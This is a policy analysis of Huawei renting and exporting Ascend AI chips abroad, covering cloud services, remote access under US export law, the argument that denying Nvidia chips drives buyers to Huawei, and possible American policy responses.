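A customer that wants to train or adapt its own model can rent whole servers. Its engineers log in remotely, install their programs and manage the work much as they would on their own machines. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Service Selection*, a guide to its AI platform, lists monthly and yearly contracts for these servers.

A customer that only needs a model's output can pay Huawei to run a finished model, such as one of DeepSeek's. The customer's software sends text to the model, and Huawei charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Huawei has already adapted the model to its chips, so the customer avoids the programming work that makes Ascend hardware difficult to use.

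According to the guide, Huawei Cloud's token service runs only on Huawei's own AI chips, the Ascends, but its rented servers can contain either Ascends or GPUs. A company that announces it has moved its AI work to Huawei Cloud may therefore still be using American hardware.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the first services abroad

Huawei's first known offer of remote Ascend computing came in July 2025, during its sales campaign in the Gulf and Thailand. It proposed access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China with 384 Ascend 910C chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B in UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025) attributes the offer of remote access to the short supply of 910Cs. Remote access let Huawei show foreign customers its best product while keeping every chip available for Chinese customers.

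In September 2025 Huawei Cloud launched a token service on CloudMatrix 384. It also promoted its AI data centres in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Anhui to customers that did not want to build their own. Huawei claimed that each chip ran models three to four times as fast as Nvidia's H20, a weak comparison that it later repeated in South Korea.

Huawei (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud also introduced its AI Compute Service in Hong Kong, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in 2025. Huawei Cloud had described the service as powered by CloudMatrix 384, so customers there were probably using Ascend chips. It is unclear whether Huawei installed the chips in those places or connected customers to data centres in China. If it installed them locally, some Ascends left China in 2025 without being sold to foreign buyers.

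| Location | What Huawei offered or planned | Evidence about the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | AI Compute Service in 2025; token service by January 2026 | Token service runs on Huawei's own chips |
| Singapore | AI Compute Service in 2025; token service from April 2026 | Probably Ascends; location not stated |
| Thailand | AI Compute Service in 2025; new cluster service announced in July 2026 | Probably Ascends; location not stated |
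| Indonesia | AI Compute Service in 2025 | Probably Ascends; location not stated |
| Riyadh | Rented AI servers | Huawei's chips or GPUs |
| Türkiye | Local AI computing planned by early 2026 | Type not stated |
| Nigeria | Local AI cloud launched in August 2026 | Type not stated |

The table combines the ModelArts guide with several company announcements. Huawei Cloud (2026) confirmed in January that the token service was active in Hong Kong and also described the Turkish plan, while its *Press Releases* covers the Nigerian launch. Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Version Mapping* shows that the company released a platform version with Ascend support in all its international regions. This release makes it easier to add Ascend chips later but does not show that any are already in those regions.

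Huawei named two customers when it brought the token service to Singapore, and neither is good evidence of foreign demand for Ascends. One was iFlytek, its Chinese partner in the Egyptian bid, which chose Singapore as the first stop in its overseas expansion. Huawei said iFlytek had set up training resources for a large language model within two weeks and trained for 60 days without interruption. The other was Green and Smart Mobility, a Vietnamese transport company that uses ModelArts to detect violations and warn of risks. ModelArts can run on GPUs, and Huawei did not say which chips Green and Smart Mobility used.

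### Latin America

In June 2026 Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, confirmed that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips for cloud and AI services in the region. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Chen gave no timeline and said the 950 series was still in the early stages of deployment in China. Alibaba and ByteDance were already buying the first of these chips, the 950PR, so Latin American data centres would have had to compete for them with two of China's largest technology companies.

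Huawei has reason to use Ascends to offer powerful AI computing in the region, because it is on the Entity List and cannot expect a licence for Nvidia's best chips. It already has a sales network there that includes Movistar in Argentina. In Brazil, the November 2026 rule has since made Nvidia chips harder to obtain for any operator without an American parent, which could bring Huawei more customers.

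As of early December, Huawei is not known to have installed Ascend 950s anywhere in Latin America. It promoted its AI infrastructure and token service at a summit in Brazil in October, but gave no date for bringing Ascend chips to the region in its summary of the event. Brazilian customers may be able to use the chips through the new overseas service without waiting for Huawei to install any locally.

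### The Ascend 950 service

Huawei introduced its AI Cluster Service in June 2026. In September it announced that the latest version would launch in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) confirms that the launch abroad happened on schedule.

The system behind Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service connects 1,024 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Together they can perform up to 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second, or twice as many at 4 bits. Huawei had planned for up to 8,192 chips in one Atlas 950 system, but now lists versions with 64 or 1,024.

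A customer that rented all 1,024 chips would have the equivalent of about 500 H100s. Matching the arithmetic used to train Grok 4 would take

6.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 6.4 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 20 years at peak 8-bit speed. The system is much better suited to running models, adapting existing ones or training small ones.

Huawei says it can combine far more chips, with a maximum of more than 100,000 chips and 200 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to Converge Digest. That is 2,000 trillion operations a second per chip, the 950's 4-bit speed. At peak 8-bit speed, a cluster of that size could do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4 in about 74 days, and all the chips would stay in China. But it would take almost a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei is unlikely to give a foreign customer that many while Chinese companies are waiting.

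Huawei also promises reliability, which matters because DeepSeek failed to train a model on earlier Ascend chips. Gibson (2026) reports in *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud* that the service supports more than 40 days of stable training and can recover from a fault within 10 minutes. Huawei also claims 20 percent more tokens per second than with its previous service.

#### Where the chips are

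Huawei did not name the foreign regions, prices or customers when it announced the service. Huawei Cloud (2026) had presented the cluster service in Bangkok in July as part of a package available for Thailand, where it has three groups of data centres. This makes Thailand a likely market, but the chips serving it could be in China.

Chinese companies have built at least one Ascend 950 cluster in China for foreign users. It opened in mid-November in the coastal city of Shantou, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) (roughly, "Huawei presents first 'export' AI cluster based on Ascend 950DT accelerators"). The cluster is at a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Users abroad send their data to Shantou and receive the answers by the same route, which is known in China as "token export".

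Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates the cluster, which Huawei and several other Chinese companies developed for 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. If each 950DT cost $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, that budget would buy at most 7,500 chips. Spending on buildings and networks would reduce that number, as would Huawei's price increase if it applied. It is unclear whether Huawei Cloud's overseas service uses this cluster.

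Without published prices, only a rough cost comparison is possible. A $20,000 chip written off over four years of continuous use costs about 57 cents an hour, before electricity, networking and staff. A $40,000 Nvidia B300 costs about $1.14 on the same basis but is much more powerful. Huawei would probably need a large discount to attract customers who can also rent B300s.

### Other Chinese clouds

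TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* reports that in August 2026 Alibaba began selling time on a system of AI chips it designed, the Zhenwu M890, but so far only to users in China. The first chips are in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and TechNode reports that customers can rent them in groups of 64.

Outside China, Alibaba's advanced offerings have used American chips, which customers have had trouble getting. Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *Alibaba Cloud*, part of a rating of AI cloud companies, found that Alibaba's Nvidia H100s and B200s were not readily available for testing in most public regions. It describes Alibaba's main focus as the Chinese market.

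It is less clear which chips Tencent rents to customers abroad. According to ServerNews, its president, Martin Lau, said in November that new American limits on remote access to AI chips would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of alternatives. His remark suggests that Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, but not which chips Tencent offers foreign customers.

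A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to the chips it runs on. A foreign company could use Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips, and Huawei's token service has offered Meta's Llama, an American model, on Huawei's own chips. Of the three clouds, only Huawei's is known to offer Chinese AI chips to customers abroad.

### Renting compared with buying

| | Buying Ascends | Renting from Huawei locally | Renting chips in China |
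|---|---|---|---|
| Data control | Customer can keep data on its own premises | Data can stay in the country, but Huawei runs the machines | Data travels to China |
| Delay | Lowest | Low | Small in Southeast Asia, noticeable in Latin America |
| Dependence | Needs Huawei for parts and updates | Huawei can end the service | Huawei can end the service, and access depends on international cables |
| Visibility to outsiders | Shipments and a building to inspect | Shipments to Huawei, but not its customers | Very little |

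A government's main reason to buy is control over its data. A government like Malaysia's, which wants to keep its data from foreign authorities, would gain little by sending it to Shantou. A local Huawei cloud region reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a Chinese company still controls the machines. Huawei says customers in Thailand can manage their own encryption keys and keep Huawei's administrators out of their data. Encryption protects stored files well, but a model ordinarily has to process prompts unencrypted. Huawei has also announced "confidential inference", which is meant to protect data during processing, but a defence ministry would have to trust Huawei's design.

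Distance is a fairly small obstacle to serving foreign customers from China. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request from Singapore to Shantou and back, at least 5,600 kilometres, takes nearly 30 milliseconds. The round trip from São Paulo is at least 36,000 kilometres and takes 180 milliseconds or more. A chatbot that needs several seconds to write an answer would seem only slightly slower. The delay would matter more for a voice assistant or an AI agent that makes dozens of requests in sequence. It hardly matters for training once the customer has uploaded its data.

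Customers that rent Ascend computing depend more on Huawei's goodwill than those that buy the chips, because they could lose access as soon as their contracts ended. An owner could keep using its chips for years if Huawei stopped supporting them. But customers that rent can also leave more easily, because they have no hardware to write off. The GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models that Huawei offers in Singapore have open weights, so other clouds can run them on Nvidia chips. Leaving would be harder for a customer that had built its work around Huawei's tools, such as AgentArts, a platform for AI agents that Huawei plans to sell abroad from 30 December 2026.

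Rented computing is much harder for outsiders to see than exported chips. An order of 2,008 chips, like the one Huawei proposed to Egypt, involves tenders, cargo and a data centre, any of which can attract the State Department's attention. If a ministry rents the same number, the only traces may be a contract and some encrypted internet traffic, and American officials might not learn of it unless the ministry or Huawei told them. But Huawei would know how much computing the ministry used and when, and for token services it would also handle the prompts.

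### Whether GP10 reaches a remote user

General Prohibition 10 (GP10), the American ban behind the May 2025 guidance, covers using a chip as well as buying one. BIS could therefore argue that a Thai company breaches GP10 by running programs on Ascends in Shantou, if the company knows that the chips were probably made in violation of American export law. The company could reply that Huawei uses the chips and sells it only the results.

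The customer could also point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on rented computing, but these would be of limited help because GP10 applies to several kinds of dealing with an item, and the customer can breach it without exporting anything.

BIS would have a stronger case against a customer who rents a dedicated server than against one who pays per token. The server customer chooses the hardware, decides what it runs and may keep it for a year, which is close to the ordinary meaning of using it. A customer who pays per token has no control over the chip and may not know what it is. Huawei tells these customers in its guide that they do not need to understand its chips. It would be easier to prove that customers of the new cluster service knew which chip they were using, because Huawei advertises the service as based on the Ascend 950.

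Lichtenbaum's doubts about BIS's broad reading of GP10 matter here too, because a business that adds a Huawei-hosted chatbot to its website is even further removed from the chip than the component suppliers he discussed.

The November 2026 rule, which BIS wrote to deal with remote access, does not settle the matter. It restricts what foreign data centres with American chips may provide to Chinese companies, whereas Huawei's service gives foreign companies access to Chinese chips. The rule could still affect where Huawei puts those chips. If BIS is right that Ascends fall under American export law, Huawei would need a licence to send Ascend 950s to its own data centres in Thailand or Brazil, but customers there can use chips in Shantou without any shipment.

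### Renting and the shortage of chips

If Huawei rents a chip to a foreign customer instead of selling it, it can give the same chip to a Chinese company as soon as the contract ends. A 1,024-chip system could serve six foreign customers in a year if each needed it for two months. Huawei could also rent a few dozen chips at a time to customers too small to justify a shipment and a team of engineers.

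Keeping the chips in China also lets Huawei use them more fully. São Paulo is 11 hours behind Beijing, so Brazilian offices could send requests to chips that are less busy during the Chinese night. Chinese developers can also use those hours for training and other work that does not need an immediate answer, which would reduce the capacity left for customers abroad.

None of this increases the number of chips Huawei can make, and chips used by foreign customers are not available to Chinese ones. The November rule may also raise Chinese demand. If many foreign data centres fail to get the licences they now need to serve Chinese companies with American chips, the Chinese companies will need other chips, and Huawei will have less capacity for customers abroad.

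## Whether a second supplier weakens denial

When the United States withholds chips and the buyer gets equivalent ones from Huawei, an American company loses a sale and American officials gain nothing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, have used versions of this argument against tight export controls. Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia, which is a strong argument for large orders but a much weaker one for small orders.

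### The backfill argument

Huang and Sacks have not set out the argument formally, but their public statements amount to five premises:

1. Buyers that cannot get American chips turn to Huawei.
2. Their orders pay for better chips and more production.
3. Developers who use the chips write software for them, which makes the chips easier for the next buyer to use.
4. Foreign buyers eventually find that they can do without American chips.
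5. American officials then have nothing left to withhold, and lose their influence over how those buyers use AI.

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2025 that companies turn to Huawei "to fill the gap" where American platforms are absent (GuruFocus' *Nvidia Faces $5.5 Billion Hit as Huang Flags Huawei AI Challenge*, 2025). In a paper for the US government, which The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's production and sales would soar if Nvidia stayed shut out of China, and that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". On software, Huang argued that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that they should build on American technology (Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*). He has also called the Chinese market "a springboard to global success"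 (GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*).

Huang was mainly asking for permission to sell to China. Sacks also applied the argument to third countries, citing Malaysia's short-lived Ascend plan as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," he said in July 2025 (The National, 2025). One can accept the argument for Malaysia and reject it for China, as Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, more or less did in May 2025. He agreed with Huang that the rest of the world should run on American chips and models, while the administration kept its restrictions on China.

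Both men had reasons to favor the argument. Nvidia wants access to a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Sacks was defending policies he had supported in office. These interests are a reason to check what the argument leaves out, though they do not make it wrong. Nvidia's paper gave no date by which Huawei could supply the world and did not mention that Huawei's chips are slower.

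The idea that a second supplier weakens denial predates AI chips. Rhodium Group traces it to the "foreign availability" argument against controlling exports of goods that the target can buy elsewhere. Under the EAR's test for foreign availability, a foreign product must be comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Rhodium Group writes that the Biden administration played the argument down and that the Trump administration revived it for China. Huawei's chips would have failed the EAR test on both quality and quantity in 2026.

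### The reply from supporters of controls

In the most detailed reply, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, Chris McGuire argued that Huawei has no chips to spare because Chinese demand exceeds everything it can make. If so, looser American rules add to the world's total supply of compute without displacing any Ascends. A company in Johor may try to buy Ascends if BIS refuses its Nvidia order, but Huawei would make just as many if BIS approved the order, and would sell them to someone else.

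This objection weakens the second premise most. Shortages of memory and factory capacity limit Huawei's output, and for now extra orders from abroad would relieve neither. Those orders could still raise prices, giving Huawei more money for research and for deposits on future memory, but Chinese customers have already pushed prices up without demand from third countries.

Huang's remedy could also backfire. McGuire warned that selling H200s to China could free Ascend chips for export, perhaps in subsidised data centres for developing countries.

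The White House had used much higher estimates of Huawei's production. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), reports on the decision to allow H200 sales cited official estimates that Ascend 910C production would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is 430,000.

Beijing's behaviour has also weakened Huang's case. Within a week of Trump's decision, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips" and doubted that the plan would work (Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). Nvidia later reported that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Huang blamed American controls when he said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely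 conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026)). The controls did give Chinese companies a reason to change supplier, but the Chinese government has since protected Huawei's home market even from sales that Washington allows.

McGuire also misjudged China's refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. He thought it was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China then got access to a much better chip and restricted that as well, though it may have been holding out for an even better one.

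The debate had moved little by late 2026. Huang told House committees on 1 December that controls could leave Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale and standards. In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had taken the opposite position: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Amodei also has an interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. His statement is about China and is compatible with selling freely to third countries.

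Supporters of controls have the stronger argument for the next year or two, but their reply depends on a shortage that may not last. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output would grow more than tenfold by 2030. The second premise would then become more plausible, since foreign orders could pay for expansion that Chinese orders alone did not justify.

### When Huawei can take Nvidia's place

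The first premise also leaves out some options. A buyer without an American licence can wait, rent from an American cloud company, buy from a smuggler or do without. The buyer will purchase from Huawei only if Huawei has enough chips and wants to sell them, the chips perform adequately, and the buyer can use the software and is ready to bear American retaliation.

| Condition | Government order of about 2,000 Ascends | Commercial campus planned for 35,000 Nvidia chips |
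|---|---|---|
| Enough chips | Probably met | Not met in 2026 |
| Adequate performance | Met for running and adapting models | Doubtful, because customers compare prices with other clouds |
| Usable software | Met for popular Chinese models | Doubtful, because customers bring their own programs |
| Willingness to sell | Likely, if the order has political value | Unlikely while Chinese customers are waiting |
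| Readiness to bear retaliation | Depends on what else the country needs from Washington | Rare, because the operator needs American customers and lenders |

Software is the condition most likely to change soon. *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model. If it succeeds, buyers would no longer have to choose models to suit their chips. Performance remains a problem even in China, where Liang found in August 2026 that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200.

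### How much a 2,000-chip order replaces

A simple formula measures how far Huawei makes up for chips the United States withholds:

share replaced = Ascends offered × relative performance ÷ American chips denied.

Relative performance is what one Ascend can do as a fraction of what one denied chip can do. Take Huawei's Egyptian bid of 2,008 chips, and assume that all of them are Ascend 950DTs. Compare it with the 35,000 GB300s that Washington authorised for one Gulf company in November 2025, and suppose that Washington had refused them. A 950DT performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and the Nvidia chip 13,500 trillion, so relative performance is 0.148. The share replaced is

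2,008 × 0.148 ÷ 35,000 = 0.0085,

or less than 1 percent. The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Ascends offered | Relative performance | Nvidia chips denied | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 4-bit speed | 2,008 | 0.148 | 35,000 | 0.9 percent |
| Ascends fall short of their specifications | 2,008 | 0.111 | 35,000 | 0.6 percent |
| Memory bandwidth matters most | 2,008 | 0.5 | 35,000 | 2.9 percent |
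| Ten times as many Ascends | 20,080 | 0.148 | 35,000 | 8.5 percent |
| Small buyer, 4-bit speed | 2,008 | 0.148 | 500 | 60 percent |
| Small buyer, memory bandwidth | 2,008 | 0.5 | 500 | 201 percent |

The second row is based on DeepSeek's experience with the 910C, which reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance rather than the 80 percent implied by its specifications. Nobody has published a similar test of the 950DT.

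How much Huawei's offer weakens a denial depends more on the number of chips denied than on anything known about the Ascend. The offer is negligible by every measure in the table when compared with the chips for a Gulf campus. But for a ministry that wanted 500 Nvidia chips, it provides more than half of their arithmetic performance and twice their memory bandwidth.

To match the 35,000 GB300s authorised for one Gulf company, Huawei would have to supply about 236,000 950DTs for equal 4-bit speed, almost three-quarters of those Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, or 70,000 for equal bandwidth. McGuire concluded that 35,000 GB300s had half the processing power of all the chips Huawei made in 2025. He estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, which makes the authorisation equivalent to about 175,000 Ascends, a little under half of his middle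 estimate of 400,000 for Huawei's output. Epoch AI has since estimated that output at 800,000, which reduces the share to about a fifth.

The formula assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the buyer wanted all the chips it was denied and would value a partial replacement in proportion to its size. A company planning to rent out 35,000 Nvidia chips would not have a viable business with 1 percent of them, but that may be enough for a government that mostly wanted a secure place to run one model.

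### Effects on the four aims

#### Large-scale training

Of the four aims, preventing large-scale training is the one Huawei threatens least. Suppose a buyer wanted to match the training of Grok 4 in six months, using 950DTs that reached 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. It would need

6.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 100,000 chips.

That target is also out of date. According to McGuire, the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that rate holds, a leading model in July 2027 will take almost 18 times as much computing power to train as Grok 4. A buyer would need about 1.8 million 950DTs to train it, which is more than the number of chips of all kinds that Huawei will make in 2026.

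A country prevented from training a leading model can still download and run a capable Chinese one. A buyer with 2,000 Ascends could also adapt such a model to purposes its developer never intended. Withholding chips limits how many copies a government can run and how quickly it can improve them, but published models would remain available even under a perfect monopoly on chips.

#### Security and reporting duties

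Surveillance needs even less computing. A model that finds people and vehicles in video might use around 100 billion operations per frame. At ten frames a second, each camera needs 10¹² operations a second. A 950DT running at a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed could handle 100 cameras, and the 600 chips in the inference part of Huawei's Egyptian bid could handle 60,000 if they were all 950DTs. Decoding the video and searching for faces in a national database would reduce that number, but a small order could still support a large surveillance system.

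A government with that option has less reason to accept American reporting duties or limits on use. How much less depends on the value of Huawei's offer after retaliation:

most costly conditions a buyer will accept = value of American chips − (value of Huawei's offer − cost of retaliation).

Huawei's offer doesn't change which conditions a buyer will accept for American chips if retaliation for taking the offer would cost more than it is worth. For example, a ministry might value American chips at $100 million and Huawei's offer at $60 million, after subtracting the price of each. With no second supplier, it would accept any conditions on the American chips that cost it less than $100 million. If it expects retaliation to cost $40 million, Huawei's offer lowers that ceiling to $80 million. If it expects retaliation to cost $70 million, the ceiling stays at $100 million.

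A Gulf company negotiating for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips would value the same Huawei offer at about 1 percent of the American one, so the offer would barely change the strictest conditions the company would accept for American chips. American officials can therefore keep demanding strict security from the largest buyers. But they stand to lose influence over small government systems, some of which have the most sensitive uses.

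#### Chinese companies and American chips abroad

Ascend chips have little direct effect on this aim, since Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad usually want Nvidia chips. They could matter indirectly if data-centre operators gave up Nvidia chips to keep their Chinese tenants.

Operators in Southeast Asia began to face this choice in November 2026. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers that they cannot ship servers already on order, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If the first premise of the backfill argument is right, Huawei should soon receive orders from companies that have buildings and electricity but no chips. No such order had become public by early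 December, but two or three weeks is too short for a fair test.

Smuggling is a bigger problem for denial than Ascend exports are. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the Middle East Institute's rate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that is about 750,000 chips. The estimate rests partly on trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap. Even half that many smuggled chips would provide far more computing power than Huawei has offered to all its known foreign customers.

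#### Diplomatic bargaining

A Huawei bid can affect diplomacy without leading to a sale, as the American response in Egypt showed. American officials can still get something in return for chips, but they now have to compete for the customer's business and can no longer set the terms of access on their own.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, one speaker said that both sides of the debate over Nvidia's sales to China expect American influence to fall if third countries rely on Chinese AI providers. They disagree on whether selling more American chips to China makes that more likely.

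### The 5G comparison

Huang told the House committees that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". Huawei has some of the same advantages in selling Ascends. It maintains telephone networks in many of the countries that might buy them, it knows their ministries, and Chinese banks can finance a complete system. Replacing equipment after it is installed is expensive, as the British operator BT found.

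The 5G comparison is a poor warning about export controls. The United States had no major manufacturer of 5G radio equipment, so it did not lose that market by refusing to sell. Countries that wanted an alternative to Huawei generally went to Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland. Many operators considered Huawei's 5G equipment as good as its rivals' and cheaper, and Huawei could fill the orders. In AI chips, the leading supplier is American and its product is better than Huawei's.

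Export controls hurt Huawei's 5G business. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials then concluded they could no longer be confident in the supply chain for Huawei's equipment, and in July the British government ordered operators to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Huawei lost British customers over doubts about future supply, and it could lose Ascend customers the same way, since a buyer has to wonder whether Huawei will have enough memory to fill the next order.

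AI chips also age faster than mobile masts. The Middle East Institute points out that an advanced chip stays near the top of the market only briefly before the next generation arrives. A government that chose Ascends in 2027 would probably be buying again within about five years. By then its staff would know Huawei's tools and its building would have Huawei's cooling and networks, but switching suppliers would not mean removing equipment with a decade of life left.

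### Blocs or mixed suppliers

A supply bloc would require governments to take most of their chips, software and cloud services from China. Chinese companies don't yet have much capacity to supply them. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company had installed a large cluster of AI chips in a data centre it owned outside China. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he cited a forecast that the ratio would reach nine by 2027.

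When no one forbids it, a country is more likely to mix American and Chinese suppliers than to choose one side. Southeast Asia has attracted billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese technology companies, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). Malaysia mixed suppliers in 5G, with Ericsson equipment in its first network and Huawei and ZTE equipment in its second. Its government could likewise process its own files on Ascend chips and let commercial operators use Nvidia. Lee finds that Chinese technology in the Middle East is "broader than it is deep", with much of the activity in surveillance and smart cities, while American companies get the large AI data centres.

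A country can use chips from both suppliers without much technical difficulty, though a single company that did so would need two sets of engineers and two stocks of spare parts.

American and Chinese laws could make it harder to mix suppliers than the technology does. To get Nvidia chips, G42 and Humain promised to avoid Huawei, while companies that help carry out American restrictions risk penalties under Chinese law. So far Washington has demanded exclusivity from companies but left their governments free to deal with both sides. If it demanded the same from whole countries, some where the American data-centre industry is small might choose China, which would help create the bloc that American policy was meant to prevent.

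### Conditions on Chinese exports

Little is public about the conditions that China or Huawei attaches to Ascend exports. Lee notes that the terms of many Chinese technology deals in the Gulf remain undisclosed, and contracts for AI chips could also contain undisclosed obligations. The lack of published Chinese requirements comparable to BIS's inventory logs and inspections is therefore weak evidence that Chinese sellers impose no conditions.

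China has the legal means to impose conditions. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets officials demand certificates of who will use a controlled item and for what. It is less clear that they would use the law for AI safety. In the Egyptian bid, the sellers' offer included surveillance.

BIS wants foreign operators to protect American models from theft. That condition would lose much of its purpose in an Ascend data centre, because the buyer would probably run Chinese models that anyone can already download. Conditions on large training runs would also matter less, because the buyer could not carry one out. Protecting citizens' data would matter as much as before.

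A supplier may control its customers more through service than through contracts. Huawei and iFlytek reportedly proposed to run the Egyptian system themselves. A company that installs the updates and replaces the parts can pressure a customer without writing any conditions into the contract, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Buyers who choose Huawei to escape American demands could face Chinese demands that are less predictable because they are unpublished.

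### Policy responses

The friendliest response to Huawei's offer is to match it with American chips, loans and training. Much of this could cost little. The Middle East Institute recommends that the Commerce Department publish its security requirements and set a timetable between approval and delivery, because delays use up part of the short period when a chip is most valuable. However, Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told the Associated Press that Nvidia's troubles in Congress could lead to longer licence reviews.

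Larger subsidies would encourage governments to seek a bid from Huawei just to obtain a subsidy. Such a bid costs Huawei little, and American officials cannot easily tell whether the buyer intends to accept it. Matching Huawei's offer would also require officials to decide whether to equip a surveillance system because China would otherwise do so.

Washington could instead use BIS's guidance on Ascend chips to punish buyers. The main objection is that a buyer cut off from American chips has no further reason to follow American rules and a strong reason to order more from Huawei. China has also threatened penalties, and in 2025 Lim described the likely result as a binary choice between Nvidia and Huawei.

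Tighter controls on chipmaking tools would limit Huawei's exports by restricting chip production in China. If Chinese factories could not make more memory and processors, Huawei would have little to export, and the United States would not have to argue with each buyer separately. Amodei supports banning sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Wen reports that American lawmakers want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, so more legislation may follow.

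Such controls need the consent of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies would lose sales in one of their largest markets. They also don't affect machines China already owns, and they give it more reason to build its own. Lim cites a 2025 CSIS report that called it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, "even with extremely aggressive export controls". But the report was about AI in general, and Huawei's continuing memory shortage suggests that controls on components can hold back chip production for longer.

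The United States and China could also agree on common conditions for exports, such as security standards for data centres and notice of very large clusters. In the 1970s, the United States, the Soviet Union and other nuclear exporters similarly set shared safeguards so that buyers could not use competition between suppliers to get looser terms. Common conditions for AI chips would restore some of the control that a second supplier takes away, and they would remain useful if Huawei's exports grew.

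China has little reason to accept common export conditions while it is behind, because fewer conditions are one of the few advantages Huawei can offer. The United States, for its part, would have to treat Ascend exports as legitimate trade after telling the world that the chips probably violate American law. Disputes over evasion already complicate talks between the two governments. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reported in September that a blacklisted Chinese server maker's American subsidiary had added to the uncertainty around a planned summit on AI. The nuclear suppliers all feared the spread of the bomb, whereas Washington and Beijing would first have to find uses of AI chips in third countries that worry them both. Large training runs by unknown actors are more likely to worry both than police cameras are.
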